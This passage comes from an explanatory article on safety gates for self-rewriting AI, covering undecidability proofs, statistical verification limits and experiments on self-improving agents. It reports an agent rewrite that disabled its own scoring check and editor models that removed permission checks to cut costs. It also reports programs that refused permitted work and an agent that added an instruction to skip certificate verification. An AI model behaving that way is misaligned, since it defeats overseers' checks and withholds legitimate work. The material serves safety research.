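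The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives the example of whether a program's description has at most 100 states, which a computer can check by counting. A gate can therefore always determine whether the fallback's code has changed, but not always whether its behaviour has changed.

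The proof relies on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Nayebi uses this to show that nobody can write a general safety test for agents that an attacker may have altered in any way. For any program $P$, there is an agent that does something catastrophic if $P$ stops and otherwise stays idle. A test that could always determine whether such an agent will ever misbehave could also determine whether $P$ stops, which is impossible. In the plant, the agent could be a controller that runs $P$ in the background and deletes the monitor if $P$ ever finishes.

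### A rewrite that depends on the gate's answer

A gate is *sound* if it accepts only good rewrites, and *complete* if it accepts all of them. For a utility gate, a rewrite is good if it raises utility, and for an invariant gate, if it preserves the invariant. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since refusing every rewrite makes a gate sound and accepting every rewrite makes it complete.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* shows that no gate that always answers can be both, by constructing a rewrite that the gate must get wrong. In its model, a program scores 1 if it stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0. Otherwise it scores 0. The present program scores 0, and the candidate, $q$, runs a copy of the gate on its own text:

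$$q \text{ outputs } \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the gate accepts } q \\ 1 & \text{if the gate refuses } q \end{cases}$$

Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result about programs that refer to their own text, guarantees that there is a program $q$ that is no better than the present one if the gate accepts it, but a real improvement if the gate refuses it.

The same construction works for the plant's fallback. Suppose a candidate runs a copy of the gate on itself when it starts, then deletes the monitor if the gate accepts and keeps it if the gate refuses. A sound gate has to refuse this candidate. Once refused, the candidate would keep the fallback, so the gate has refused a harmless rewrite. An engineer who sees the refusal can work out that the rewrite is harmless, but the gate cannot accept it on those grounds, because accepting it would make it harmful.

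*The Self-Improvement Problem* extends the proof to any score that depends only on a program's behaviour and can take at least two comparable values, so the result limits invariant gates as well as utility gates. Schmidhuber's $u$ also counts computing time, so the formal statement does not quite cover it. The construction still works if the difference between the two outcomes is worth more than the time needed to run the gate once.

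Several weaker requirements fail too. A program that only has to find one improvement in a list of candidates can still go wrong, because the list can include a candidate whose behaviour depends on which one the program picks. Letting the gate make random choices and err up to a third of the time does not help either, because a computer could work through every possible sequence of choices and adopt the more likely verdict. That would produce the sound and complete gate that the theorem rules out. Hiding the gate makes it harder for an outsider to write such a candidate, but this would not work on a Gödel machine, which can read all its own software.

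### Tests with a time limit

A gate can always answer correctly if it has less to decide. *The Self-Improvement Problem* proves this for a gate that tries a fixed number of candidates, limits the time for generating each one, and runs each for at most $T$ steps. A candidate that runs the whole gate inside itself needs more than $T$ steps, so it scores 0 and the earlier trick fails.

The gate is then sound and complete for the score a program reaches within $T$ steps, which may differ from the score that matters. Suppose ten kinds of slow leak can raise the reactor's pressure, and each takes two hours to do any harm. The present fallback handles all ten but needs an hour to respond, so a test that stops each simulation after a minute gives it a score of 0. Each rewrite then makes the response to one kind of leak immediate and removes the response to another. After five rewrites, the test score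 has risen from 0 to 5, but the fallback handles only five of the ten kinds of leak. *The Self-Improvement Problem* proves that such sequences exist even without self-reference or an adversary, and recommends an occasional test with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss.

Nayebi also shows that a test becomes workable if it covers only a fixed number of interactions. A randomised algorithm can then check efficiently whether an agent will misbehave in that window, without revealing private data such as the agent's parameters. According to Nayebi, this is practical for windows as long as those in current adversarial tests of language models, which run to thousands of tokens (short pieces of text). The test does not cover even the first interaction after the window, and simulation may miss rare failures inside it. If an agent misbehaves in one run out of a million, 10,000 independent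 runs will show no failure about 99 percent of the time.

A time limit is less of a problem for an invariant with a deadline, because running a test for $k$ steps shows whether the controller responded to a particular trigger. But establishing the invariant by testing alone would require trying every sequence of gauge readings that could come before the trigger.

### Gates that rely on statistics

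Some gates estimate whether a rewrite is safe from a few of its features. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asks whether such a gate can keep its total risk finite while accepting an unlimited number of improvements. Let $\delta_n$ be the probability that the gate accepts the $n$th rewrite if it is unsafe, and $\text{TPR}_n$ (the true positive rate) the probability that it accepts the rewrite if it is safe. The two requirements are

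$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \delta_n < \infty \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \text{TPR}_n = \infty$$

Scrivens assumes that safe and unsafe rewrites overlap, so that any range of feature values that safe rewrites can produce is also one that unsafe rewrites can produce. If the two distributions are not too different, then

$$\text{TPR}_n \leq C\,\delta_n^{\beta}$$

for some constants $C$ and $\beta$, with $\beta$ between 0 and 1. The reason is that every set of feature values the gate accepts lets in some rewrites of both kinds. The gate can reduce $\delta_n$ only by accepting a smaller set, and that also reduces $\text{TPR}_n$.

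For example, suppose the gate uses one feature, whose values for safe and unsafe rewrites follow two bell curves one standard deviation apart. The inequality then holds with $C \approx 2.72$ and $\beta = 2/3$. If the designers set $\delta_n = 1/n^2$, the total risk is finite, but $\text{TPR}_n$ is at most $2.72/n^{4/3}$, and these bounds add up to less than 10. Even if every proposed rewrite were safe, the gate would accept fewer than ten of them on average, however long the machine ran.

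The impossibility depends on how fast the risk falls. Scrivens proves it for risks that shrink at least as fast as $1/n^p$ with $p > 1$, but acknowledges that a slower schedule such as $1/(n \ln^2 n)$ may meet both requirements. Over a fixed number of rewrites, every schedule limits the share of safe rewrites the gate can accept. With the same bell curves and a total risk of 1 over a million rewrites, the gate can accept at most about 87 in every million safe ones.

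The proposed escape is to check how far a rewrite is from a version that engineers have already verified. Suppose the verified controller always stays at least $m$ bar below the dangerous pressure, and each unit of change in its settings raises the pressure by at most $L$ bar. Any change smaller than $m/L$ units is then safe. If $m$ is 4 and $L$ is 2, the gate can safely accept every change smaller than 2 units, as long as both figures are right.

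Scrivens tried this on GPT-2, an early language model, by varying 147,456 parameters. A change counted as safe if the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, stayed below twice its starting value. All 50 sampled changes inside the permitted distance were safe. The gate would have refused all 100 sampled changes outside it, although 92 of them were safe. The experiment is a weak test of whether the estimate of $L$ was right, because the formula $m/L$ gives a distance of about 97 and Scrivens capped it at 2.53.

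Scrivens concludes that safety gates should verify rewrites instead of classifying them, but the distance check also sorts rewrites into two classes. It can avoid errors because it uses all the parameters, and each complete set of parameters is either safe or unsafe. The impossibility result assumes a gate whose features don't determine whether a rewrite is safe, so it doesn't limit a gate that demands proofs, whether of utility or of an invariant. The same inequality applies to either kind of gate if it relies on statistics about overlapping features.

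The distance check also works poorly for code rewrites. Deleting the one line that calls the monitor barely changes the text but removes the fallback. The check is better suited to adjusting numbers in the planner, though even there every accepted version must stay close to the original unless engineers verify a new starting point.

### Safety after the next rewrite

Gumbau Mezquita asks whether an algorithm can predict if a program will stay safe after its next self-modification. In this model, a computable rule turns each program into its successor, whose behaviour depends only on the present program's behaviour. The rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. A program that never outputs anything counts as unsafe, and so does its successor. Gumbau Mezquita proves that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it and its successor have the same safety status. This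 is another case of Rice's theorem, because having a successor with the same safety status is a property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

Gumbau Mezquita claims that the question stays undecidable even when the present program is known to be safe, and that therefore only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting safety certificate. An example in the same paper shows that this does not follow. In the example, a program is "safe" if it gives an output for every input, and the rule produces a successor that gives no output for any input except possibly 0. The successor of a safe program is always unsafe, so an algorithm that always answers "unsafe" is never wrong. The hard part is telling whether the present program is safe.

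The claim is true for some other rules. Suppose the successor keeps the fallback only if the present program would eventually stop when given a certain input. Knowing that the fallback works now then doesn't settle whether it will work after the rewrite. But designers can avoid this problem by choosing a rule such as an invariant gate that has true axioms and also protects itself, which still lets the planner's behaviour keep changing. The model also leaves out many machines with such a gate, because a Gödel machine looks for proofs about its own text, and two programs that behave identically may find different proofs and so adopt different successors.

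Another theorem by Gumbau Mezquita shows a more serious limit of testing. Suppose that at each stage a test checks a program's behaviour on a finite set of inputs and passes the program if every result is correct. Then there is a sequence of programs that behave correctly on the tested inputs and wrongly on all others, so every program passes but none is safe. A proof can avoid this problem because it works from the program's text and can cover all inputs at once.

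### From "undecidable" to "cannot be assured"

These theorems show that no single method can correctly decide, for every program, whether it will keep its fallback. They don't rule out a proof that a particular program will keep it, so a gate can accept only rewrites that come with such a proof. Checking a finished proof always takes a finite time, so this gate always reaches a verdict, and it is sound if its axioms are true.

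*The Self-Improvement Problem* shows that, with its simple score, any gate that accepts only rewrites with a proof misses infinitely many real improvements. Its standard example of such a gate is the Gödel machine. A computer can list every rewrite that has a proof by generating all possible proofs one after another, but it cannot list every real improvement. To do that, it would have to recognise that the present program scores 0, and if that program runs forever, no finite amount of watching can confirm this. The same is true of harmless rewrites of the fallback, since no finite run shows that a program will respond to every future trigger.

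Schmidhuber grants that only trivial improvements may be provable, if "trivial" is taken in the extreme sense of Rice's theorem. He replies that many results in computer science are trivial in this sense, yet scientists don't regard them as trivial. He adds that Rice's theorem concerns infinite classes of functions, while a typical Gödel machine deals with a limited number of events in a limited lifetime. He also writes that if a rewrite's usefulness has no proof, "then humans cannot do much either".

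The point about limited lifetimes is correct, but it doesn't make every question practical to answer. A computer with one megabyte of memory has about $10^{2{,}400{,}000}$ possible states. Without new inputs, it must eventually stop or repeat a state, so in principle another computer could work out everything it will ever do, but no real computer could go through that many states. Gumbau Mezquita makes the same point about chess, which is finite but far too large to search completely. The remark about humans is less reassuring for a fallback than for a faster subroutine. Engineers accept safety equipment partly because of tests and years of use, but a gate that requires proof would reject that evidence unless its axioms specified how much weight to give it.

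### The price of a harmless rewrite

Suppose the plant has two identical pressure gauges, and a rewrite makes the monitor divide its readings between them. Both gauges then wear out more slowly, which saves 1.5 units over the plant's life. To choose a gauge, the new monitor starts with the number of the current control cycle, halves it if it is even or triples it and adds 1 if it is odd, and repeats this until it reaches 1. An even number of steps selects the left gauge, and an odd number the right. Cycle 27, for example, takes 111 steps and selects the right gauge. An automatic search for programs might produce this rule, though no engineer would write it.

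The Collatz conjecture says that every number reaches 1. Every number anyone has tried does, but nobody has proved that all numbers do. If the monitor came to a number that never reached 1, it would get stuck and stop reading the gauges. An invariant gate that requires a reading on every cycle, with no end date, therefore has to refuse the rewrite until the machine finds a proof. If the rewrite is harmless, refusing it loses the plant 1.5 units without making it safer.

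If the lifetime is limited, as in Schmidhuber's reply, the machine can find a proof. At one cycle per second, a plant that runs for 30 years has fewer than a billion cycles. The machine can check every cycle number in advance and will find that each one reaches 1 in fewer than 1,000 steps. It can also change the rewrite so that the monitor uses the left gauge whenever the step count reaches 1,000. The proof that the monitor always reads a gauge is then short whatever the plant's lifetime, and the plant keeps almost all of the 1.5 units.

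## What happens to safety checks in agents that rewrite themselves today

Today's self-rewriting agents accept changes based on test scores, not proofs, so experiments with them bear on the Gödel machine only by analogy. The experiments can still show how a useful rewrite can break a safety check and whether the system recovers.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a coding agent that edits its own Python code. They considered it impossible in practice to prove that most changes help, so they tested each new version on programming tasks. Over 80 rounds, the agent's success rate on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, rose from 20 to 50 percent. The agent's language model stayed the same, so the gains came from better tools and working methods, such as replacing a few lines of a file instead of overwriting all of it.

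The system is more permissive than a utility gate. It adds a new version to its archive if the version compiles and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. A higher score only makes the system more likely to choose that version for further rewriting. The ability to edit code is therefore the one invariant that every rewrite must preserve, and the system tests for it but doesn't require rewrites to preserve safety checks.

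Zhang, Hu and colleagues warn that repeated rewriting could amplify misaligned behaviour if the tests leave out safety. They ran the agents in sandboxes with time limits and found no evidence of harmful behaviour. In a separate experiment, however, one rewrite earned a perfect score by disabling the check that scored it. For later systems, they suggest exploring a part that the agent cannot modify and that can halt the rest. This would be much like a fallback outside the rewritable code.

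### A permission check and a new rule

In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied safety checks directly by having language models improve small programs over many generations. The programs handled requests that need permission, such as reading data in a session, writing to a folder, using a tool or acting with a user's consent. Each history started with a correct program. In every generation, a language model called the editor proposed two new versions, and the gate tested them alongside the current one. The researchers told the editor to lower running costs or make the code clearer, and always to keep the permission rules.

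The test environment records every action independently of the program, so the program can't hide an unauthorised action or pass by refusing every request.

The permission check resembles the plant's monitor because it uses resources on every request. In one set of tasks, asking the permission service uses 12 units and carrying out the action uses 1. The first program asks every time. An editor can make it use fewer resources by storing the answer with the version number of the user's token, a kind of digital pass. Looking up the version number uses 1 unit, and if it hasn't changed, the program reuses the stored answer. For ten requests with the same token, this reduces the total from 130 units to 32. The change is safe under the original rules because the version number changes whenever the token's permission does.

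After four generations, the researchers introduced a new rule. In one variant, a token is valid only while someone else holds a separate grant. If that person loses the grant, the token becomes invalid but its version number stays the same. The program that reuses an earlier answer when the version number hasn't changed then carries out an unauthorised action. The first program still works correctly because it queries the permission service every time.

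Each of three editors produced 24 histories. Of the 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had reached by then, 22 were unsafe under the new rule, although all 24 had passed every test under the old one. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs tended to fail by refusing permitted work, while Qwen3 Coder's remained correct. The first program was correct in all 72 histories. Zhang, Wang and colleagues added two thirds of the histories after seeing pilot results, but the share of unsafe GPT-5.6 Sol programs was similar in the pilot (7 of 8) and the added histories (15 of 16).

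In other runs, where the rules stayed the same, GPT-5.6 Sol's programs were correct in all 792 generations. A long record of safe rewrites therefore did not predict what would happen under a new rule. The plant's pressure limit had the same weakness when the operators changed the gauge.

### Choosing programs by old scores

Recovery depended on how the system chose which program to run. When the gate tested the current program and the new proposals under the new rule, no unsafe program remained one generation later. When the system chose from an archive by stored scores, it was still running unsafe programs in all 22 histories at the end, six generations after the change. Retesting only the program that the editor would revise next made no difference, because the system could still run a different, unsafe one.

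Zhang, Wang and colleagues repeated the test with selection code from the Darwin Gödel Machine and from OpenEvolve, an open-source system for evolving programs. In 22 of 48 histories, by coincidence the same number as before, stored scores kept unsafe programs running even though the archive also contained a correct program. In one history, the unsafe program dated from iteration 3 and had a stored score of about 0.108, though it would have scored 0 on the new tests. Correct programs from iterations 9 and 13 were available, but the system kept choosing the unsafe one until the run ended at iteration 100. When the researchers refreshed the scores, the system switched to the program from iteration 13 before the editor had written any new code.

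The table compares the two ways of choosing after 60 edits. A "fully correct" program takes no unauthorised action and completes all the permitted work.

| Result, out of 48 histories | Old scores | Refreshed scores |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe on the original tests | 22 | 0 |
| Fully correct on the original tests | 7 | 48 |
| Unsafe on independent tests | 25 | 3 |
| Fully correct on independent tests | 6 | 43 |

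The original tests here include those for the new rule. The independent tests combine events in ways the original tests do not, and they exposed faults that refreshing the scores had missed. One of the three remaining unsafe programs stored a separate answer for each request but only one version number for all of them. After a permission changed, checking one request updated the shared number, so the outdated answer to another request looked current.

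### When every candidate fails

Detecting an unsafe program does not stop it from running. Let $w_{g-1}$ be the current program and $A_g$ the set of programs that pass the tests in generation $g$, out of the current program and the two proposals. Under what Zhang, Wang and colleagues call the keep rule, the next program is

$$w_g = \begin{cases} \text{the best program in } A_g & \text{if any program passes} \\ w_{g-1} & \text{if none passes} \end{cases}$$

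The second line leaves the current program running even though it has just failed.

Other self-improving systems have similar rules. *VeriHarness* (2026) describes a system that checks the work of AI agents and improves its own library of checking skills. The system keeps its current library if every candidate does worse. *Scale and Selection* (2026) keeps the current version of a robot agent's software unless the new one scores strictly higher. VeriHarness accepts ties, as Schmidhuber's relaxed target theorem would, while the robot system rejects them, as the strict version would. Both systems compare candidates only with the current version, so they can keep a version that has become unsafe if no candidate scores well enough to replace it.

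A Gödel machine also follows the keep rule when it finds no acceptable rewrite.

To test an alternative, Zhang, Wang and colleagues took 42 programs that had already failed and had GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each propose two repairs for each program. Both repairs failed in 6 cases with GPT-5.6 Sol and 8 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Keeping the current program restored safety in none of these cases, and going back to the first program restored it in all of them. These results follow almost directly from the set-up, because the current program was known to be unsafe and the first was known to be correct. The repair failure rate is more informative, because even with capable editors, both repairs failed in 14 of 84 attempts, or one in six.

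A weaker editor can take much longer to repair unsafe code. In a follow-up with three editors, the keep rule left unsafe code running for a total of 346 generations after full testing had begun, 345 of them in Qwen3 Coder's histories. Giving the editor a different program to revise can help. When three weaker editors revised the failed programs, 14 of 42 histories were still unsafe after six generations, compared with only 1 when they revised the first program instead. With GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5, nearly all the histories recovered either way.

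A gate therefore needs a rule for what to run when nothing passes. An invariant gate at the plant blocks successors without a working fallback, but it does not stop a current program whose own fallback has become useless. One version of the gate would even make things worse. Suppose the gate requires only a proof of

$$I(p_n) \rightarrow I(p_{n+1})$$

and the operators add an axiom about the new gauge, from which the machine can prove that $I(p_n)$ is false. An implication with a false first part is always true, so the machine can now prove it for any successor at all, including one with no fallback. Requiring a proof of $I(p_{n+1})$ itself closes this gap. The gate should also close the feed valve and keep the reactor idle until some program passes.

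### Checking the fallback itself

Going back to the first program worked because that program still satisfied the new rule. In another experiment by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, a new requirement for receipts made every stored program, including the first, fail in all 24 histories. The system could then either run a program known to be faulty or pause until the editor produced a repair. The repair took one generation in 23 histories and two in the other.

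Another common choice is to restore the latest version that passed all its tests. In the 72 histories, 20 of these versions were unsafe after the rule change and another 15 had other faults, so nearly half would have been bad replacements. A fallback should have to pass the current tests before it takes over, and the system should pause if no fallback passes. The same applies to the backup controller in a Simplex architecture after the plant changes.

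Returning to an earlier version raises further problems in physical machines. In *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out that an old grasping program may not work with the newer software around it, so engineers need to restore a matching set of versions. Restoring software also can't repair a crushed object or a damaged gripper. Similarly, restoring the plant's earlier controller won't remove a stronger pump that a later one installed. Luo and colleagues recommend recording which versions of the other parts each safety check was tested with, and treating the check as out of date when any of those parts changes. They inferred this from known failures, and nobody has yet tested it over several generations of a self-revising robot.

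### What the safeguards cost

Strict testing still allowed useful rewrites. Zhang, Wang and colleagues followed 288 histories for 12 generations under several kinds of gate. The permission rules stayed the same, and the editor tried to reduce running costs.

| Safeguard | Unsafe at the end | Fully correct at the end | Average cost saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the tests at first, all from generation 4 | 65 | 193 | 60.9% |
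| A guard that blocks unauthorised actions | 0 | 253 | 47.9% |
| All tests from the start | 0 | 288 | 43.4% |
| Return to an older version that passes current tests | 0 | 288 | 43.5% |

The weakest safeguard saved the most, partly because some programs skipped work the rules required. The guard resembles the chip outside the plant's software. It stopped every unauthorised action but could not make a faulty program complete the permitted work.

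The savings don't include the cost of testing. If each new version handles only one batch of work, testing costs more than the rewrites save. With 100 batches per version, the total cost with full testing is about 63 percent of what the first program would have cost.

These histories also show the effect of a utility gate's incentive to reduce running cost. Among the consent histories with the weakest safeguard, 60 of the 61 changes from a safe program to an unsafe one reduced that cost. But editors also broke checks without this incentive. In six consent histories, Qwen3 Coder was told to make the code clearer, and the system ignored cost when it chose between versions. All six ended with an unsafe program.

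The researchers designed the permission tasks for this purpose, and the effect may be weaker elsewhere. They also had models revise the working notes and history selection of airline and retail customer service agents. When a customer withdrew consent, the agents proposed an unauthorised change in 16 of 168 tests before the revisions and 14 of 168 after them. There is no sign here that the revisions made the agents less safe.

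### When the test itself is wrong

In the permission experiments, the researchers supplied correct tests that the programs couldn't change. A system that writes its own tests can save a mistake and pass it on. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SEAR*, let language-model agents practise robot tasks and store useful code and notes for later tasks. They found that the library often helped, but that a wrong belief saved in it also carried over. Luo and colleagues describe one simulated run from this study in which the agent saved a program to judge whether attempts had succeeded. The program later marked 699 attempts as successful, about 91 percent of them wrongly. That run ended with a success rate of 4.6 percent, compared with 15.5 and 23.6 percent in two similar runs without the faulty judge. Three runs are too few to show how much of the difference the faulty judge caused.

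An accurate test can still mislead if it is too small, because a revision can pass by luck and later revisions then build on it. In *Scale and Selection*, a language model revised a robot agent's software for 30 rounds, and the system kept a revision only if it scored higher. With 100 trials per round, success on new tasks rose from 51 to 67 percent. With 10 trials per round, success on the training tasks rose from 30 to 70 percent, but success on new tasks reached only 54 percent. According to *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), 5 trials per round left the agent at 47 percent, worse than where it started.

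An average score can also hide the loss of one ability. *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes a revision that took a robot's routine for reaching into a microwave and applied it to every fixture in the kitchen. The revision passed its test, but in the next full evaluation the robot lost 79 successes at placing objects on a stove. Undoing the revision restored them. Another system in the same review limits such losses, much as an invariant gate would. It rejected a revision that raised the number of completed trials from 7 to 11 out of 50, because one task had lost two earlier successes and the limit was one.

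A system can learn to remove a safety check because of a faulty test. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on Hyperagents, a system that can revise its own improvement procedure. Some of its training tasks used websites with self-signed security certificates, which normally fail verification, so the system added a standing instruction to skip verification. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on clean tasks.

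### What a proof-based gate would have done

A proof-based gate would have prevented some of these failures. The program that shared one version number between several requests passed its tests because no test contained the sequence of events that triggers the failure. A proof that the program never acts without permission would have to cover every sequence, so if the axioms are true, no such proof exists for that program. For the same reason, an invariant gate would not accept a rewrite because of a few lucky trials.

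Neither a utility gate nor an invariant gate would have prevented the main failure. Under the original rules, a Gödel machine could have an axiom that a token's version number changes whenever its permission does. From this axiom it could prove that storing the answers raises utility and that the program still never acts without permission, so both gates would accept the rewrite. The new rule would later make the axiom false, but the machine would still accept the proof until somebody corrected the axiom.

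The failure rates don't carry over to a Gödel machine either. The figure of 22 in 24 comes from one language model writing programs for a particular set of prices and rules. A proof searcher would find different rewrites in a different order, and it would have no instruction to keep the permission rules unless the designers built them into $u$ or the gate. The programs in the permission experiments couldn't rewrite the gate, and the Darwin Gödel Machine couldn't change how it managed its archive, so these experiments don't test whether an invariant gate can protect itself or whether a machine can get past the Löbian obstacle.

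Designers could have kept the permission check through the rule change with a stricter invariant that requires the program to query the permission service before every action. The gate would then block the program from storing answers, whatever the axioms imply about version numbers. In the example with ten requests, the program would continue to use 130 units instead of 32.
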